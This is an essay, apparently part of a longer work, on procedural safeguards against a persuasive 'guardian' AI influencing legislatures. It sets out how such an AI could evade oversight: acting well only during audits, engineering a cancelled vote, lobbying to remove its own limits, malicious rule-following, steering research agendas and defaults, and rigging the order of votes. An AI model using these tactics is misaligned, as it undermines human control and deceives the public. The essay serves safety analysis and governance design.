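Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a threshold for "harmful manipulation", at which a model could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, probably causing severe harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, partly because the harm would come slowly and because it expects "social defenses" to help.

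This threshold fits a guardian badly because it covers people who misuse a model to manipulate others. A guardian that argued on its own initiative would fall under a separate part of the framework, on models that might undermine human control. For misuse, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before it releases a model to outsiders, but not before its own staff use it. Yet a guardian would talk to its developers first, and they could change its rules.

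### Rules an AI learns and rules that others enforce

The Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution contain rules that a model learns in training. These rules apply wherever the model is used, including in private conversations that no inspector sees, but only to the extent that training succeeds. OpenAI admits that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) repeats this caveat for the latest version.

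*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models for compliance with their developers' published rules. The best Anthropic model scored 84 per cent on average and the best OpenAI model 79 per cent, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. Newer models may do better, but a guardian that detected an audit could behave well only until the audit ended.

An outside body can enforce a rule whether or not the AI accepts it, but only if it can detect a breach and respond. A fine would not deter an AI that doesn't care about money, and switching off the guardian AI would leave people without protection from plagues.

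A better penalty might be to cancel whatever the guardian gained. If it privately lobbied legislators to close the laboratories, a court could void their vote, much as a party to a formal hearing may lose its case for contacting officials in private. People could enforce this penalty by voiding the decision, without having to control the AI. But the guardian could exploit the penalty. If the legislature were about to vote to keep the laboratories open, the guardian could secretly lobby for that result, let someone find out, and have the vote cancelled.

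Neither kind of rule is independent of the company if the company decides when it applies. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the framework, describes several of its changes as improvements but faults it for relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

### Inspectors are hearers too

Anyone who monitors the guardian has to read what it writes, so the most diligent inspectors will be the most exposed to its arguments. Some rules give it less to argue about than others. An inspector, or software, can count its words without judging its reasons. But to decide whether a danger is imminent, or whether a notice fairly describes the guardian's aims, an inspector has to weigh the guardian's explanation, which will be persuasive.

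The legislature could divide the work so that the officials who question the guardian never rule on its conduct. Those who rule could work from logs and written evidence, without talking to the guardian, and serve short terms. This would reduce their exposure to its arguments, but short terms would leave them inexperienced, and they would probably want an AI to help them read millions of pages.

People already consult AIs about the rules for AIs. When Mowshowitz compared the two versions of the Model Spec, he noticed that OpenAI had made its rule on controlling side effects easier to override, and he passed on Claude Opus's assessment that the change made no practical difference. This is harmless when a blogger asks one company's model about another company's rules, but it would be less so if inspectors asked the guardian, or a model built from it, whether an amendment to the guardian's limits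 mattered.

### Persuading people to relax the rules

The safeguards limit the guardian's influence over public decisions, but whether to keep them is itself a public decision. The guardian could therefore use its remaining influence to get rid of them. This self-reference problem resembles the flaw in Goertzel's majority clause, which the AI could satisfy by changing the majority's mind.

The longer the guardian can argue against a rule, the more likely the rule is to be dropped. If the guardian has a 10 per cent chance each year of persuading the legislature to drop a rule, the chance that the rule survives ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Dropping one rule also makes the others easier to drop, because the guardian can then argue more freely. For the same reason, anyone who wants to restore the rule must out-argue a guardian that is more persuasive than it was when it got the rule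 removed.

Forbidding the guardian to discuss its own limits would stop it from asking for more freedom, but it could still report facts that make the case. After a near miss, it might truthfully say that it identified the dangerous parcel on Monday and had to wait until Thursday to be asked. It could also obey the rules so rigidly that people suffered and demanded a change, as workers do when they follow every regulation to the letter instead of striking. Even a guardian with no such plan would build up a record of good advice, and people would reasonably ask why they were still restricting it.

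If the rules are causing deaths, the guardian may know before anyone else, so banning it from discussing them would hide information the legislature needs. Under OpenAI's revised Spec, by contrast, models should report disagreements with decisions that people have made. As a compromise, the guardian could submit facts about the rules' effects to an independent body, in writing and in public, and only that body could recommend changes.

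Delay would help for the same reason that a second vote on closure would. Sweden amends its constitution only after two identical votes in parliament with a general election between them. If a legislature voted on an amendment again a year later, most of the guardian's influence would have faded, provided the guardian had said nothing relevant in the meantime. But delay would also keep a harmful rule in force for a year after everyone had agreed it was harmful.

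A supermajority requirement raises the skill the guardian needs to win a vote, but it doesn't limit what a sufficiently skilled guardian can do. Suppose 30 of 101 legislators already want to relax a rule and 71 don't. If the guardian converted 48 per cent of its opponents, as the AI did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would gain about 34 votes, for a total of 64. That is enough for a simple majority, which takes 51 votes, but not for a two-thirds majority, which takes 68. A guardian that converted 54 per cent would have enough votes for both.

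A supermajority requirement can also protect a bad rule. If strengthening the safeguards also required two-thirds, the guardian could block any attempt to strengthen them by persuading 34 members. It would make more sense to require two-thirds to loosen a rule and a simple majority to tighten it. Somebody would then have to decide whether each amendment loosens or tightens the rules, and many amendments do some of both.

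The legislature could go further and put some rules beyond amendment, as Germany's constitution does with its protection of human dignity. But people who can't change a rule can still reinterpret it. If a rule allowed the guardian to warn of "imminent" danger, the guardian would only have to persuade judges that a danger ten years away was imminent.

### Persuaded people who repeat the argument

All six safeguards restrict what the guardian says, but none covers a person who hears its argument, agrees with it and repeats it. That person can talk to anyone in private for as long as they like, without an opposing advocate or any notice of the guardian's aims.

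*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI tries to turn him against a longtime adviser. The AI tells him that the adviser is undermining him. His chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent lately. A think tank publishes an AI-written report on the adviser's mistakes, and angry emails arrive from constituents, some of whom don't exist. When he asks for the case against the accusation, the AI gives him the weakest counterarguments it can find. This is a worst case, since the essay assumes a hostile AI and no precautions. But a guardian wouldn't need forged emails if enough real constituents agreed with it.

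Suppose the politician thinks each of six sources would be twice as likely to accuse the adviser if the accusation were true as if it were false. If the sources are independent, they multiply the odds by 2⁶, or 64. If all six are repeating one AI, the odds should only double, as they would with a single source. If he counted them separately, he would make the same mistake as the hearers in Levy's model, who treat coordinated messages as separate evidence, but he would have even less chance of noticing because his chief of staff sincerely believes what she tells him.

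A law against repeating the guardian's arguments would be intolerable, because people have every right to repeat them. Governments could require officials to record when an AI supplied or drafted part of a briefing. This rule would cover the think tank's report if the official who cited it knew who wrote it, but people often forget where they got an idea. The essay on misaligned AIs suggests other precautions, such as denying an AI a large shared memory across government, to make it harder for its copies to coordinate, and placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can expose each other's lies. Its author doubts that either would be enough, partly because politicians who trust a very capable AI will get more done than those who stop to check it.

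### Choosing what people study and vote on

The guardian can also influence a decision without arguing for either side, by affecting which studies are done. If a legislator draws ten studies at random from a complete list, the guardian can't choose which she reads, but it may have advised scientists on which questions to study. Suppose it recommended research on accidents more often than research on medical benefits, and 70 of the 100 studies on the list now favour closing the gene-synthesis laboratories. A typical draw would contain seven studies for closure and three against. If she starts at even odds and each study again doubles or halves them, she would end up 94 per cent sure that the laboratories should close, even though the draw was random and the studies were honest. A research council could reduce this influence by reserving part of its budget for questions that the guardian did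 not suggest, or by asking the opposing advocate to choose half of the questions.

Defaults offer another route, because many people accept whatever happens if they do nothing. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported in 2003 that about 12 per cent of Germans, who had to opt in, were registered as consenting to organ donation, compared with nearly all Austrians, who had to opt out. A guardian that drafted a safety law could include a clause closing every laboratory after five years unless the legislature voted to renew its licence. Legislators who would never have voted for closure might let it happen by failing to agree on a renewal.

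The order of votes can matter even more. Suppose three equal groups of legislators must choose between closing the laboratories, licensing them and doing nothing:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Close | License | Nothing |
| B | License | Nothing | Close |
| C | Nothing | Close | License |

Group C thinks licensing would be expensive and useless, so it would prefer closure if the state must act at all. Two of the three groups prefer closure to licensing, two prefer licensing to no action, and two prefer no action to closure, so each option would lose a majority vote to one of the others.

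1. The guardian suggests that the legislature first choose between licensing and doing nothing. Groups A and B vote for licensing.
2. The legislature then chooses between licensing and closure. Groups A and C vote for closure.

The laboratories close even though two-thirds of the legislature would rather have done nothing. The guardian didn't change anyone's mind; it only needed to know what each group wanted. Legislators who saw this coming could vote differently in the first round. A simple rule that the last vote must always be between the surviving proposal and doing nothing would also prevent this outcome, because closure would lose that vote.

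### What happened when America required balance

The United States tried a form of mandatory opposition from 1949 to 1987. Under the Fairness Doctrine, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required radio and television stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and to air contrasting views on them. Stations did not have to give those views equal time, and they could usually choose who spoke for the other side.

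The fairness doctrine had its clearest success with cigarettes. In 1967 the FCC decided that stations which ran cigarette advertisements must also broadcast warnings about smoking. Stations aired roughly one warning for every three advertisements, and cigarette consumption per adult fell until 1970. When Congress banned the advertisements from the air in 1971, stations no longer had to carry the warnings, and consumption rose again for a few years. Other things were changing too, but this suggests that accurate counterarguments can do a lot of good even when they are outnumbered.

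The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in 1969, largely because there were too few frequencies for everyone to broadcast. By 1985 the FCC had concluded that audiences had plenty of stations to choose from, and that the doctrine discouraged the coverage of controversial issues it was meant to promote, because stations that avoided those issues didn't have to air replies. Congress passed a bill in 1987 to make the doctrine law, but President Reagan vetoed it, and the FCC abandoned the doctrine that August in a case about advertisements for a nuclear power plant.

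The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa later found that news, talk and similar formats grew from about 7 per cent of AM radio stations in 1987 to about 28 per cent in 1995. This fits the FCC's complaint, though AM stations were also losing their music audience to FM and needed something else to broadcast.

Under the fairness doctrine, a station had to give up its own airtime for a reply, which gave it a reason to keep quiet. A guardian wouldn't have that reason if the public paid for its opponent. The stations' right to choose who replied is a clearer warning. A station could comply by picking a dull speaker, and a guardian that chose its own opponent could do the same.

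The doctrine's history also shows that officials can misuse a rule about balance. Bill Ruder, who served in the Kennedy administration, later admitted that Democrats had used fairness complaints to harass right-wing broadcasters, hoping they would give up. A government that disliked the guardian's warnings could similarly overwhelm it with complaints.

### One campaign under all six rules

Suppose the guardian decides that desktop DNA synthesisers, machines that let any laboratory print its own genetic material, must be banned worldwide. A legislature has already imposed all six safeguards, with an exception for urgent warnings.

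1. The guardian may not raise the subject. It warns the legislature about one machine that someone is using to print part of a dangerous virus, and police seize it. A committee then asks how to prevent another case.
2. The guardian recommends a register of machines. Its notice of intent must also disclose that it expects to argue for a ban if the register turns up more misuse.
3. It has to publish the recommendation to everyone and may not talk to committee members alone.
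4. An independent checker reviews each factual claim before publication.
5. An opposing advocate, with access to the same data, presents the medical research that the machines make possible and argues against a ban as well as the register.
6. The guardian may write only 1,000 words a month on the subject, so the argument takes most of a year.

Several of these rules work better together. The opponent can answer the guardian's case because the case is public, and can prepare for the ban because the notice revealed it. The checker can tell whether a claim is true but not what the guardian left out, and the opponent can supply what is missing.

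The word limit also makes checking feasible. At about 30 words a claim, 1,000 words contain about 33 claims, and a checker who spent two hours on each would finish in under two weeks. If the guardian could instead hold a million conversations with 37 claims in each, and only one claim in 1,000 were new, checking the 37,000 new claims would take the same person about 40 years.

Combining safeguards would reduce an AI's influence by a proportion, but wouldn't cap it. In separate experiments, disclosing intent removed about half of an AI's influence, limits on length and speed about 30 per cent, and withholding personal data about 5 per cent. If each safeguard still removed the same share of the remaining influence when combined, an AI that could move people 12 points would move them about 4, and one that could move them 60 points would still move them about 20.

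Other rules contradict each other. The ask-only rule was supposed to keep unrequested proposals out of the debate, but the notice of intent requires the guardian to disclose them. The committee asked only about prevention, for example, yet the guardian has to mention a ban. Legislators should probably accept this, because a plan is more dangerous when they can't see it.

The ask-only rule also conflicts with the public-only rule. Under the ask-only rule, the guardian's answers should go only to the person who asked, but the public-only rule forbids private messages. The legislature could resolve this by letting only its committees ask about policy, in open session, and by putting the answers in an archive that people can consult but the guardian can't promote. Ordinary citizens could then no longer ask about policy themselves.

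The word limit conflicts with almost all the other safeguards. The guardian can't fit its sources, its notice of intent and the conditions under which it would drop the idea of a ban into 1,000 words. If the limit exempts supporting evidence, the guardian can move its arguments into a 10,000-page appendix. If it doesn't, people must judge a complicated case from a summary, which will weaken a true argument with many steps more than it weakens a slogan. A reasonable compromise would be to exempt only material that the checker or the opponent has requested, because the guardian would then no longer decide how much there is to read.

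The exception for warnings could undermine all six rules. An urgent message about a virus can't wait for the checker, the opponent or next month's word allowance. Whoever hears it will be frightened and will have heard only from the guardian. The legislature could allow the warning immediately but require every lasting measure to go through the full procedure. Police could then seize the machine that day, while the ban would have to wait for months.

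Enforcement is hardest because the safeguards may not apply in every country where the ban has to. In a country without them, the guardian could campaign privately, at any length and with no opponent. If that country banned the machines and then refused to trade with countries that hadn't, its diplomats would argue for the ban abroad, and the safeguards would not apply to them. A treaty could require every member to impose the same rules, but the guardian could try to influence the treaty too, starting with the governments that had not yet signed.
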